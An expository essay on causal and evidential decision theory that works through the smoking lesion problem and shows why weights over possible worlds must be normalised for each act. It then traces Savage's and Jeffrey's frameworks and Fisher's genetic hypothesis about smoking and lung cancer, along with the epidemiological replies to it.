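# Decision theory when acts change hidden states: causal and evidential expected utility, and how to normalise beliefs over possible worlds

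## Acts, hidden states and how weights over possible worlds are scaled

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how its choices will turn out. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by a number reflecting how likely it is, adds up the products, and picks the option with the largest total. The rule is easy to apply when the unknown fact is unrelated to the choice, as when someone wonders whether it will rain on her walk. It becomes contentious when the two are related, which can be through influence or through evidence. A student who studies for an exam raises her chance of passing. Someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and sees heads has some reason to expect heads next time, although the first toss does not affect the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's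 *Causal Decision Theory* uses both examples to distinguish the two relations.

Two schools of decision theory are based on that difference. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent values an act using the probabilities of possible worlds conditional on the act. In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent values an act by what it would cause, holding fixed the probabilities of whatever the act cannot influence. The standard example is the smoking lesion problem. A person who enjoys smoking believes that a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people to smoke. She must decide whether to give up smoking because it is evidence that she has the lesion. Both schools answer by multiplying utilities by weights and adding the results. They disagree about which weights to use, but some facts about weights are simple arithmetic that neither school disputes.

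### The parts of a decision problem

An act is one of the options an agent chooses between. How well an act turns out usually depends on something the agent cannot check beforehand. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) call this a hidden state in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, which is about artificial agents that are part of the environment they act in. A hidden state is information the agent cannot access when it decides, but that may influence both the decision and its outcome. In their one-shot model, the state can influence the act, but the act cannot influence the state. This restriction does not follow from the state being unobservable, since an act can change a hidden state and also be a sign of it.

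A world is a full combination of act, hidden state and outcome that leaves open nothing the agent cares about. In Savage's 1954 book, which set the pattern for the modern theory, a state does not include the consequence, which is determined by the state and the act together. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) call a state that includes the consequence a "comprehensive state", and note that fixing the act leads back to Savage's model.

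The utility of a world is a number for how much the agent prefers it. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If being dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Adding the same number to every utility, which moves the zero point, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number expresses the same preferences on a different scale, like converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

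For most decision theorists, probabilities measure how confident the agent is. *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* represents all the possible worlds as one region, where the probability of a claim is the share of the area in which it is true. The conditional probability of L given S, written P(L | S), is P(L and S) divided by P(S). In the picture, this is the share of the S area in which L is also true. L and S are independent when this equals L's share of the whole region, that is, when P(L | S) = P(L).

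With these pieces the value of an act *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ w(*a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s*), summed over the hidden states *s*,

where U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the world that combines *a* with *s*, and w(*a*, *s*) is that world's weight, the number that multiplies its utility when the agent evaluates *a*. The formula leaves the choice of weights wide open. To normalise weights is to scale them so that they sum to one, and it matters a great deal whether one does this for each act or only once, for all worlds together.

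### A smoker who may have a lesion

Suppose some people have a lesion, L, which nobody can detect in advance, and cancer occurs exactly when the lesion is present. The agent chooses between smoking (S) and abstaining (not-S). She values being free of cancer at 100 and smoking at 10, and the two values add. The story is fictional, since smoking does cause lung cancer. Everitt and colleagues find the traditional story confusing for that reason and replace it with one about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The older version is still worth knowing because so much of the literature argues over it.

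Cancer follows the lesion without exception, so the act and the lesion between them settle the outcome, and four worlds cover every possibility.

| World | What happens | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and L | smokes, gets cancer | 0.32 | 10 |
| S and not-L | smokes, stays healthy | 0.08 | 110 |
| not-S and L | abstains, gets cancer | 0.18 | 0 |
| not-S and not-L | abstains, stays healthy | 0.42 | 100 |

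The first two rows sum to P(S) = 0.4, so the agent thinks she is more likely to abstain than to smoke. The first and third rows sum to P(L) = 0.5. The conditional probabilities are P(L | S) = 0.32 / 0.4 = 0.8 and P(L | not-S) = 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.3, so learning that she is about to smoke would be bad news for her.

Some philosophers think an agent should not assign a probability to her own choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice, Spohn (1977) and Levi (1991) hold that a person deliberating freely should leave aside her beliefs about what she will do. If they are right, P(L | S) is undefined, because there is no P(S) to divide by. Everitt and colleagues instead require their agent to give every act a positive probability, since it could not otherwise condition on the act. A complete table of worlds needs act probabilities, however they are then used.

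### One table, two causal stories

The example so far doesn't settle why smoking and the lesion go together, because opposite causal assumptions can produce the same table. Suppose first that the lesion causes smoking. Half the population has the lesion, and 64 per cent of those people smoke, against 16 per cent of the rest. Then 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32 of the population smokes and has the lesion, 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 smokes without it, 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 has the lesion but doesn't smoke, and 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42 neither smokes nor has the lesion. Now suppose that smoking causes the lesion. Four people in ten smoke, 80 per cent of smokers develop the lesion, and 30 per cent of abstainers develop it from other causes. The same four proportions are then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

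A larger survey that recorded only who smokes and who has the lesion would not show whether either causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the general result, due to Meek (1995), in terms of causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. If the variables are discrete and we assume nothing about the form of the laws linking them, the probabilities can narrow the graph down only to a class of graphs that all imply the same independencies. For two correlated variables, that class includes a graph with the arrow in each direction. A factor the survey did not record, perhaps a gene, could also cause both the lesion and the smoking.

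Outside knowledge can help decide between the graphs. For example, if people have the lesion from birth, smoking did not cause it. Pearl (1988) proved a similar result, that the probabilities determine the graph if the order of the variables in time is known, no common cause is missing from the list, and some technical conditions hold. But the order in time is an extra premise that cannot be inferred from the four numbers.

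The essay *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* works through a bigger case, a record of rain, sprinklers, and wet and slippery pavements. A textbook procedure produces sensible arrows if it takes the variables in one order, but in another order it produces an arrow from wet pavement to rain. Both diagrams give the same probabilities, including a 1/4 chance of rain. They differ only in what would happen if somebody kept the pavement dry with a tarpaulin. According to the sensible diagram, the tarpaulin wouldn't change the chance of rain, but according to the other it would make rain much less likely.

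The lesion example has the same structure. Suppose a coin toss, rather than inclination, decided who smokes. If the lesion causes smoking, half of the people assigned to smoke would have the lesion, the same proportion as among everyone else. If smoking causes the lesion, 80 per cent of them would have it.

When the agent considers smoking, she has to decide how much weight to give the lesion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory frames this as a question about the probability of a state *if* one performs an act, and that "if" can be read in more than one way. She could use the conditional probabilities of the lesion, 0.8 if she smokes and 0.3 if she abstains, which give smoking a value of 30 and abstaining a value of 70. Or she could use the lesion's plain probability of 0.5 for both acts, which gives 60 and 50 and so reverses the advice. As Everitt and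 colleagues observe, Savage's formula takes the probabilities for each act as given, so somebody has to specify whether the agent acts evidentially, causally or in some other way.

### Scaling the weights for each act

Under both of those readings, the weights for smoking sum to one, and so do the weights for abstaining. An easy mistake that loses this property is to multiply each world's utility by its probability in the table, then add up the two smoking worlds for smoking and the two abstaining worlds for abstaining.

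The problem is clearest in a variant where the act and the lesion are causally and probabilistically independent, because the disagreement between EDT and CDT cannot explain the result there. As before, P(S) = 0.4 and P(L) = 0.5.

| World | Joint probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and L | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| S and not-L | 0.2 | 110 | 22 |
| not-S and L | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| not-S and not-L | 0.3 | 100 | 30 |

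The lesion now has probability 0.5 whichever act she chooses, on any theory. Smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 110 = 60 and abstaining is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. She should smoke, since smoking leaves her better off by 10 whether or not she has the lesion. Yet ranking the acts by the raw products would put abstaining first, with 30 against 24 for smoking.

The weights for smoking sum to 0.4 and those for abstaining to 0.6, so each raw total is the proper value multiplied by the probability of the act (24 = 0.4 × 60 and 30 = 0.6 × 50). Abstaining scores higher only because the agent already thought she was more likely to abstain. If she had been 90 per cent sure that she would smoke, the raw totals would have been 54 for smoking and 5 for abstaining. With these utilities, the ranking reverses when P(S) passes 5/11, about 0.45, even though nothing about the lesion, the cancer or her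 tastes has changed.

The raw totals add up to 54, the agent's expected utility before she decides. Scaling the weights over all four worlds together is right for calculating that figure, but not for comparing acts. To evaluate smoking, she supposes that she smokes. Only the two smoking worlds are then possible, so their probabilities must sum to 1. Dividing each by P(S) raises it from 0.2 to 0.5. Dividing all four probabilities by the same number wouldn't help, because the total probabilities of the two acts would still be in the ratio 4 to 6.

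Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, gives the scaled and unscaled quantities separate names. The raw total for a proposition A is value(A). Its desirability, des(A), is that total divided by prob(A), or equivalently the number *x* at which *x* × prob(A) − value(A) equals zero. For smoking in the independent variant, 0.4*x* − 24 = 0, so *x* = 60.

The weights for each act sum to one across states, but the weights for a single state need not sum to one across acts. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she does not. The weights on passing and failing are 0.9 and 0.1 if she studies, and 0.2 and 0.8 if she does not. Each pair sums to one. The two weights on passing sum to 1.1, which is not a mistake because they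 belong to two suppositions that cannot both come true.

### Adding a constant to every utility

A second check can catch the error without anyone knowing the right answer beforehand. Subtracting 40 from every utility in the independent variant gives the four worlds utilities of −30, 70, −40 and 60. The raw total is then 0.2 × (−30) + 0.2 × 70 = 8 for smoking and 0.3 × (−40) + 0.3 × 60 = 6 for abstaining. Smoking now leads, whereas abstaining led by 30 to 24 before the subtraction. The properly scaled values fall from 60 to 20 for smoking and from 50 to 10 for abstaining, so smoking still leads by 10. Since the subtraction only rewrites the same preferences on another scale, a method whose ranking changes with it depends on something other than the preferences.

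Raw weights do not always favour the act the agent expects to perform. If she subtracts 110 from the value of every world, so that no world is worth more than zero, a low probability helps an act because it shrinks a loss. For the agent who was 90 per cent sure of smoking, the subtraction changes the score for smoking from 54 to −45 and the score for abstaining from 5 to −6, so abstaining now scores higher.

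The general test takes one line of algebra. Let W(*a*) be the sum of the weights for act *a*. Adding a constant *c* to every utility changes the value of *a* from V(*a*) to

V(*a*) + *c* × W(*a*).

The gap between two acts *a* and *b* therefore changes by *c* × (W(*a*) − W(*b*)). If the two acts' weights have the same sum, the gap is the same for every *c*. If the sums differ, some value of *c* will reverse the ranking, however large the original gap. With raw weights, the comparison is between 24 + 0.4*c* and 30 + 0.6*c*. These are equal at *c* = −30, and smoking ranks higher for every *c* below that.

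The common sum need not be one. If every act's weights summed to 7, dividing all the values by 7 would leave the ranking unchanged. A sum of one is convenient because it makes an act's value a true average, which lies between the utilities of the worst and best worlds the act allows, provided no weight is negative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice, Jeffrey, whose work is the classic source for EDT, departs from the usual account of the utility scale by permitting a wider family of changes that alter probabilities and utilities together. Adding a constant is still one of the permitted changes, so the test also applies on his view of utilities.

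One formulation of CDT weights each state by the probability that it *would* obtain if the agent performed the act. If the act is flipping a coin, it may be false that the coin would land heads and also false that it would land tails. In such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory, the probabilities do not sum to one.

A poor rule can also pass the test. For example, a rule could give weight one to the best world each act allows and zero to all the others. Its weights would sum to one for each act, but the agent would smoke for the sake of the 110 however likely the cancer was. EDT passes because P(L | S) and P(not-L | S) sum to one, as do the probabilities given not-S. If the lesion causes smoking and not the reverse, CDT also passes, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for both acts. Subtracting 40 from every utility in the original, correlated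 table changes the evidential values from 30 for smoking and 70 for abstaining to −10 and 30, and the causal values from 60 and 50 to 20 and 10. Each theory keeps its ranking, so the two still disagree about whether to smoke.

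## 1954 to 1965: one set of state probabilities, or one for each act

The easiest way to make every act's weights have the same sum is to give every act the same weights. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) does this by having the agent evaluate every act with one probability distribution over the states. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey gave each act its own distribution, so that a state could be more likely given one act than given another. For the smoker, Savage's method would use a probability of 0.5 for the lesion whether or not she smokes, while Jeffrey's would use 0.8 if she smokes and 0.3 if she abstains.

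### One distribution for every act

Savage illustrates his terms with an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. A state is a possible condition of whatever he is uncertain about, so the states here are "good" and "rotten". A consequence is anything that may happen to him, such as having a six-egg omelet and a saucer to wash. An act is a function that attaches one consequence to each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl attaches a six-egg omelet to "good", and no omelet and five wasted eggs to "rotten". If two acts have the same consequences in every state, Savage counts them as the same act.

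Savage gives no numbers. Suppose the cook gets 1 unit of utility from each egg he eats, loses 0.5 if he has to wash a saucer, and thinks the sixth egg has a 0.8 chance of being good.

| Act | Good (0.8) | Rotten (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Break into saucer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Throw away | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The two probabilities at the top apply to all three rows. In symbols,

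V(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*(*s*)), summed over the states *s*,

where *a*(*s*) is the consequence that act *a* attaches to state *s*. Once the P(*s*) sum to one, the weights for every act do. The cook also needs no probability for his own choice, so the dispute about whether a deliberating agent can have one does not arise.

P(*s*) does not depend on the act *a*, so the formula cannot represent a state that is more likely on one act than on another. This does no harm in the egg example, because the egg was good or rotten before the cook touched it, and reaching for the saucer neither spoils the egg nor indicates that it is spoiled.

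### When "whichever state holds" is a bad argument

Savage's sure-thing principle, his most famous, depends on using the same state probabilities for every act. He illustrates it with a businessman who is considering whether to buy a property and thinks the next presidential election matters to its value. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without waiting to find out. Savage thought this wording too loose for an axiom, since it refers to what the agent would prefer if he *knew* something. Under his formal postulate, if two acts have the same consequences unless some event B occurs, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are.

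The argument from dominance is closely related. One act dominates another if its consequence is better in every state. If the state probabilities are the same for both acts, the dominating act must have the higher expected utility, because the difference in expected utility is a weighted average of the utility differences in each state, all of which are positive.

Smoking dominates abstaining in the lesion example, since it leaves her better off by 10 with or without the lesion. If she gives the lesion the same probability *p* whether she smokes or abstains, smoking has expected utility 110 − 100*p* and abstaining has 100 − 100*p*, so smoking is better by 10 for every value of *p*.

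Now suppose that smoking causes the lesion, raising its probability from 0.3 to 0.8. Smoking is then worth 30 and abstaining 70. It is still true that she is better off by 10 if she smokes and has the lesion than if she abstains and has it, and likewise without the lesion. But she would be a fool to smoke on that account. The gap between the acts is

10 − 100 × (0.8 − 0.3) = −40.

The dominance argument includes the 10 she gains from smoking but omits the 50 she loses by making cancer more likely. Using the same *p* for both acts makes the second term zero, whatever the value of *p*. With these utilities, the argument would still happen to give the right answer if smoking raised the risk by less than 0.1, because the omitted loss would be less than 10.

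In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory, a student makes the same mistake. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns utilities to a version of the case. Passing is worth 1 with study and 5 without, while failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without. Not studying is therefore better by 4 given a pass and by 6 given a fail. But the chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.2 without, so the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

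Jeffrey's own example was the argument that a country should disarm its nuclear weapons because disarming is better whether war comes or peace lasts. This ignores the possibility that weapons deter war. The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes the second edition of Jeffrey's book, where he says the argument needs the extra premise that "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". An advocate of disarmament could try to supply this premise by arguing that weapons deter deliberate attacks but raise the risk of accidental war by the same amount. For example, if arming cuts the risk of a deliberate war from 10 to 4 per cent and raises the risk of an accidental one from 1 to 7 per cent, the total risk is 11 per cent either way. The dominance argument then works, even though arming affects the risk of each kind of war.

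### Which kind of independence?

Jeffrey's extra premise is a form of act-state independence, the condition that the states have the same probabilities whichever act the agent chooses. Logical independence, which requires only that every combination of act and state is possible, is not enough. The student's argument meets that weaker condition, since she can pass or fail whether or not she studies, but it is still bad.

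Either of two stronger conditions would rule the argument out. Causal independence means the act doesn't influence the state. Probabilistic, or evidential, independence means that P(*s* | *a*) = P(*s*), so that learning of the act would leave the agent's confidence in the state unchanged. The student's acts and states fail both conditions, but a smoker who has had her lesion from birth meets only the first, because smoking can't influence the lesion but is still evidence of it. She should smoke if dominance requires only causal independence, but the dominance argument doesn't apply to her if it requires evidential independence. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the split between the two schools to this choice of requirement, and adds that each side accuses the other of making the student's mistake.

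*Decision Problems*, the opening chapter of Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, interprets Savage as needing both kinds of independence. In *The Sure Thing*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2021) derive the sure-thing principle in causal settings from causal independence and coherence, a consistency requirement. Pearl's (2016) distinction between choosing and observing also favours a causal reading. A rational agent's deliberate act changes the outcome, whereas learning that a person smokes only helps us predict it.

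### Putting the influence into the states

An agent whose acts do influence the lesion can still use Savage's formula if she changes what she counts as a state. Savage does something similar with the eggs. The cook might not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, so knowing that the egg is rotten would not tell him what happens if he breaks it into the bowl. Savage therefore distinguishes four states, according to whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. He thought it obvious that this would work in general, although he allowed that a thorough analysis might not be trivial.

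For the smoker, the corresponding unknown is whether she would have the lesion if she smoked and whether she would have it if she didn't. There are four possible combinations, and each determines the consequence of each act.

| Response pattern | Probability | Utility of smoking | Utility of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion whatever she does | 0.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Lesion only if she smokes | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
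| Lesion only if she abstains | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| No lesion whatever she does | 0.2 | 110 | 100 |

These probabilities sum to one, and she uses them for both acts. Smoking is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 110 = 30. Abstaining is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 70. Smoking no longer dominates, because a woman who would get the lesion only if she smoked is 90 better off if she abstains. The dominance argument failed because its states, "lesion" and "no lesion", grouped this woman with people whom smoking cannot harm.

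The probabilities of the patterns also match the risks we already knew. If she smokes, she gets the lesion under the first two patterns, which have a total probability of 0.8. If she abstains, she gets it under "whatever she does" and "only if she abstains", which have a total probability of 0.3.

But those two risks do not determine all four probabilities. If smoking protects a tenth of the population from a lesion they would otherwise get, the probabilities could be 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, in the order of the table. The risks would still be 0.8 and 0.3, and the values of the acts would still be 30 and 70. The probability of "only if she abstains" could be anything from 0 to 0.2, provided the other three are adjusted to match. Setting it at 0 expresses the belief that smoking never prevents the lesion. The smoker needs an opinion about how likely smoking is to prevent the lesion in order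 to fill in Savage's table, but she doesn't need one to compare her acts.

The number of patterns also grows quickly. A pattern assigns one result to each act, so with *n* possible results and *m* acts there are *n*^*m* patterns. Two results and two acts give four. If she could choose among ten levels of smoking, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 patterns, although ten numbers would be enough to give the risk of the lesion at each level. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to plan one's whole life against every contingency, and beyond human powers even to plan a picnic that way. He recommended instead using small worlds that contain only what matters to the problem at hand, but admitted that he could not state criteria for choosing them.

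Bradley illustrates the practical difficulty with health insurance. Someone who has insurance may take less care of her health, so "good health" and "poor health" can't serve as states. Replacing them would require identifying the genetic, environmental and historical factors that determine how her health would respond to being insured. Savage's theory also requires that a consequence have the same value in every state, yet the same income may be worth more to someone who is ill and has to pay for help. Bradley argues that the requirements are hard to satisfy together, because coarse descriptions of outcomes make it easier to say what follows from an act in each state, but an outcome's value is independent of the state only if the outcome is described in detail.

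Response patterns also bring causation into decision theory, because "she would get the lesion only if she smoked" is a causal claim. The smoker's original table of four worlds does not determine the probability of that claim. The table fits the response patterns above, but it also fits a population in which the lesion is inborn and inclines people to smoke. In that population half the people have the lesion whatever they do and half lack it whatever they do, so the pattern probabilities are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. Savage's formula then gives smoking 60 and abstaining 50. To choose between the two lists of probabilities, the agent must already have a view about what causes what. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, try to go in the opposite direction and define cause and effect in terms of the basic notions of decision theory. They accept that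 causal claims may therefore vary with the set of decisions available.

### Jeffrey's conditional expected utility

Jeffrey's theory needs neither the independence condition nor the response patterns. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, its original aim was to handle, without causal concepts, cases in which the states depend on the acts.

Jeffrey's main change is to what an act is. He treats acts, states and consequences all as propositions, things that can be true or false, and an act is a proposition the agent can make true at will. As Bradley points out, whether something counts as a state or a consequence depends on the person and the setting. Rain is a state for a farmer, but a consequence for a shaman who does rain dances. Treating acts as propositions also avoids some odd options that Savage's functions allow. Someone may think she can act so that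 she arrives on time if the traffic is light and late if it is heavy. Savage also allows the function that makes her late in light traffic and on time in heavy traffic, but nobody thinks she has that option.

Since acts are propositions like any others, the agent's probability distribution can cover them too. Jeffrey's *Decision*, a later chapter in which he restates the theory, describes this as blending the agent's choices with the states of nature in a single space. Each point in the space represents a particular choice together with a particular state of everything else. The smoker's four worlds are a small example. Their probabilities sum to one over the whole table, and for each act she rescales the probabilities of the worlds in which she performs it:

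des(*a*) = Σ P(*a* and *s*) × U(*a*, *s*) / P(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a*, *s*).

The result is the act's desirability, Bolker's scaled total. For smoking, the sum before division is 0.32 × 10 + 0.08 × 110 = 12, and P(S) = 0.4, so the desirability is 12 / 0.4 = 30. For abstaining, the sum is 0.18 × 0 + 0.42 × 100 = 42, and the desirability is 42 / 0.6 = 70. Each act's weights sum to one, but the probability of the lesion differs between the two acts.

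The result does not depend on how likely she thinks she is to smoke, as long as the probabilities of the states given each act stay the same. In *Decision*, Jeffrey regards it as normal for these to stay fixed while the agent makes up her mind and the probability of an act rises towards one.

She also has to supply less than in Savage's theory, because she needs to know only how probable the lesion is given each act, not how it would respond to both. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an example in which it is hard even to find suitable states. Someone offers you either £10 or a coin flip that pays £20 on heads and nothing on tails, and will not flip the coin if you take the £10. "Heads" and "tails" don't describe what happens when there is no flip. With conditional probabilities, you can skip the states and work directly with the outcomes. The sure option gives £10 with probability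 1. The flip gives £20 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is also £10.

### Averaging, and why the partition does not matter

Jeffrey's formula applies to any proposition with a positive probability, including those the agent can't make true. An agent can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one without being able to affect the weather. In the smoker's table, the desirability of having the lesion is (0.32 × 10 + 0.18 × 0) / 0.5 = 6.4, and that of not having it is (0.08 × 110 + 0.42 × 100) / 0.5 = 101.6. These numbers measure how welcome each piece of news would be.

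All of them follow from one rule. If A and B cannot both be true, then

des(A or B) = *w* × des(A) + (1 − *w*) × des(B), where *w* = P(A | A or B).

So the desirability of "A or B" is an average of the desirabilities of A and B, and must lie between them or equal both. For instance, smoking means either smoking with the lesion or smoking without it. Given that she smokes, the probability that she has the lesion is 0.8, so the desirability of smoking is again 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 110 = 30. *The Logic of Decision* (Bolker 1998), a talk in Jeffrey's honour, starts from the corresponding condition on preferences, that if someone prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks between them. Preferences that satisfy Jeffrey's theory generally fit more than one set of probabilities for the agent.

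The averaging rule also explains why the agent can divide up the possibilities however she likes. A partition is a set of propositions exactly one of which must be true, such as "lesion" and "no lesion". Suppose she divides the smoking worlds instead by whether one of her parents smoked, with these joint probabilities:

| | Lesion (utility 10) | No lesion (utility 110) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
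| S, and a parent smoked | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| S, and no parent smoked | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The column totals are still 0.32 and 0.08. The desirability of smoking and having had a parent who smoked is (0.18 × 10 + 0.02 × 110) / 0.2 = 20. If no parent smoked, it is (0.14 × 10 + 0.06 × 110) / 0.2 = 40. Given that she smokes, the two family histories are equally likely, so the desirability of smoking is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, the same as before.

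Every partition gives the same desirability for an act *a*. Each member *t* of a partition contributes P(*t* | *a*) × des(*a* and *t*). The first factor is P(*a* and *t*) / P(*a*). The second is the sum of utility times probability over the worlds where *a* and *t* are both true, divided by P(*a* and *t*). When we multiply them, P(*a* and *t*) cancels, leaving each world's utility multiplied by its probability and divided by P(*a*). Adding up the contributions counts each *a*-world exactly once, however we group the worlds. Coarse groups work as long as the agent gives each one its average value, as with the 20 and 40 above.

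With unconditional weights, the result depends on how the states are partitioned. If smoking causes the lesion, Savage's formula gives 60 and 50 when the states are "lesion" and "no lesion", but 30 and 70 when they are response patterns. The agent has to find the right states before she can trust the answer. Bradley prefers Jeffrey's framework mainly for this reason, since people describe their decisions in many different ways and can seldom meet all of Savage's requirements at once. When the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, P(*s* | *a*) equals P(*s*) and the two formulas agree.

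### The same calculation for causes and effects

Jeffrey's calculation uses only the four joint probabilities and the four utilities, so smoking is worth 30 and abstaining 70 whether smoking causes the lesion or an inborn lesion inclines people to smoke. Every partition gives the same two numbers. Even if the agent adopts the response patterns as her states, Jeffrey's formula weights "lesion whatever she does" by its probability given the act. In the inborn case, that probability is 0.8 for smoking and 0.3 for abstaining, so the values are still 30 and 70, whereas Savage's formula gives 60 and 50.

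Jeffrey acknowledged in *Decision* that causal influence plays no role in the 1965 theory. He recounts that the difficulty became prominent through Newcomb's problem, in which an act indicates a favourable state without bringing it about. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, describes Jeffrey's rule as advising agents to choose acts in order to get evidence that desirable results will follow. Defenders of the rule can reply that it is odd to call an agent rational for choosing the less desirable of two acts, and *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts this as a point in EDT's favour. But desirability in this sense includes an act's value as news. The smoker's choice can't change whether she was born with the lesion. She is better off by 10 if she smokes in either case, yet Jeffrey's rule ranks abstaining ahead by 40.

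## 1957 to 1978: the smoking case and the probabilities of counterfactuals

In 1957 the statistician R. A. Fisher challenged the claim that smoking causes lung cancer with a serious scientific hypothesis, that an inborn condition causes both. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but philosophers later turned Fisher's hypothesis into a decision problem. In trying to solve it, they introduced a new kind of weight based on the probabilities of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if the agent performed some act. The weights for a single act can sum to less than one.

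### Fisher's genotype

Fisher (1957), in two letters to the British Medical Journal titled *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, argued that the correlation between smoking and lung cancer could be explained in two ways other than smoking causing cancer. Early cancer, or the inflammation that precedes it, might lead people to smoke. Or a person's genes might make her more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. He noted that genetically different strains of mice almost always differ in their cancers, and that the gene for blood group A makes stomach cancer more likely in humans. He conceded that genes could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common. But he thought smoking couldn't explain it either, since lung cancer was rising faster in men while smoking was spreading faster among women.

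The following year, in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) compared the smoking habits of male twins in Germany. The brothers had distinctly different habits (for example, one smoked cigarettes and the other didn't smoke) in 12 of 51 identical pairs, or 24 per cent, and in 16 of 31 fraternal pairs, or about half. "Geminus", a columnist in the New Scientist, objected that identical twins might copy each other more than fraternal twins did. In *Cancer and Smoking*, Fisher (1958) replied with figures for female identical twins. Habits differed in 4 of 27 pairs who had grown up apart and 5 of 26 who had grown up together, so imitation could hardly account for the resemblance.

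This is decent evidence that genes affect whether people smoke. But the hypothesis also requires the same genes to cause lung cancer, and the twins provide no evidence about that. Fisher only argued that groups with different genes could be expected to differ in their rates of cancer too. He didn't work out how strong the genetic effect would have to be.

### How common the factor would have to be

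Jerome Cornfield, William Haenszel and colleagues did so in 1959, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, which the International Journal of Epidemiology reprinted in 2009. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Suppose that smoking has no effect, that a fraction *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller fraction *p*₀ of non-smokers have some factor, and that the factor multiplies the risk by *g*. The smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is then

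R = (1 + *p*₁(*g* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*g* − 1)).

*R* can't exceed *p*₁/*p*₀, because the 1 added to both numerator and denominator pulls the ratio towards one. It also can't exceed *g*, and would equal *g* only if every smoker had the factor and no non-smoker did. To produce a ninefold risk, the factor must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and must multiply the risk by at least nine.

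In most cases those minimum values wouldn't be enough. If the factor multiplied the risk by 20 and 5 per cent of non-smokers had it, then 87 per cent of smokers would need to have it, more than 17 times the proportion among non-smokers. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) does a similar calculation for an observed ratio of 10.73. A factor that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk by 10.73 could account for a ratio of at most 5.63, so smoking would still have to nearly double the risk.

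Cornfield and colleagues wrote of such a factor that "no such agent has been found or suggested" (quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis*, 2021). Their bound doesn't prove that no such factor exists. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, says that they could not truly refute every objection but won the argument by showing that causation explained the whole body of evidence much better than rival explanations did. For example, Joseph Berkson had suggested that the non-smokers in the studies might have been unusually healthy at the start. The gap between the groups should then have narrowed as the studies went on, but it widened.

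Later evidence partly supports Fisher's suggestion that genes influence both smoking and lung cancer, but not his doubt that smoking causes the disease. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, report that researchers have found variants on chromosome 15 that influence smoking and also directly affect lung cancer. But at a given level of smoking, carrying two copies multiplies the odds of the disease by only about 1.7. Zhang and Small say there is no doubt that smoking causes lung cancer, even though nobody could ethically run a trial that assigned people to smoke.

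"Geminus" had noticed that Fisher's hypothesis seemed to imply that the people who were going to die of lung cancer would do so whether or not they smoked. He rejected this, and hoped that heavy smokers would not take comfort from it.

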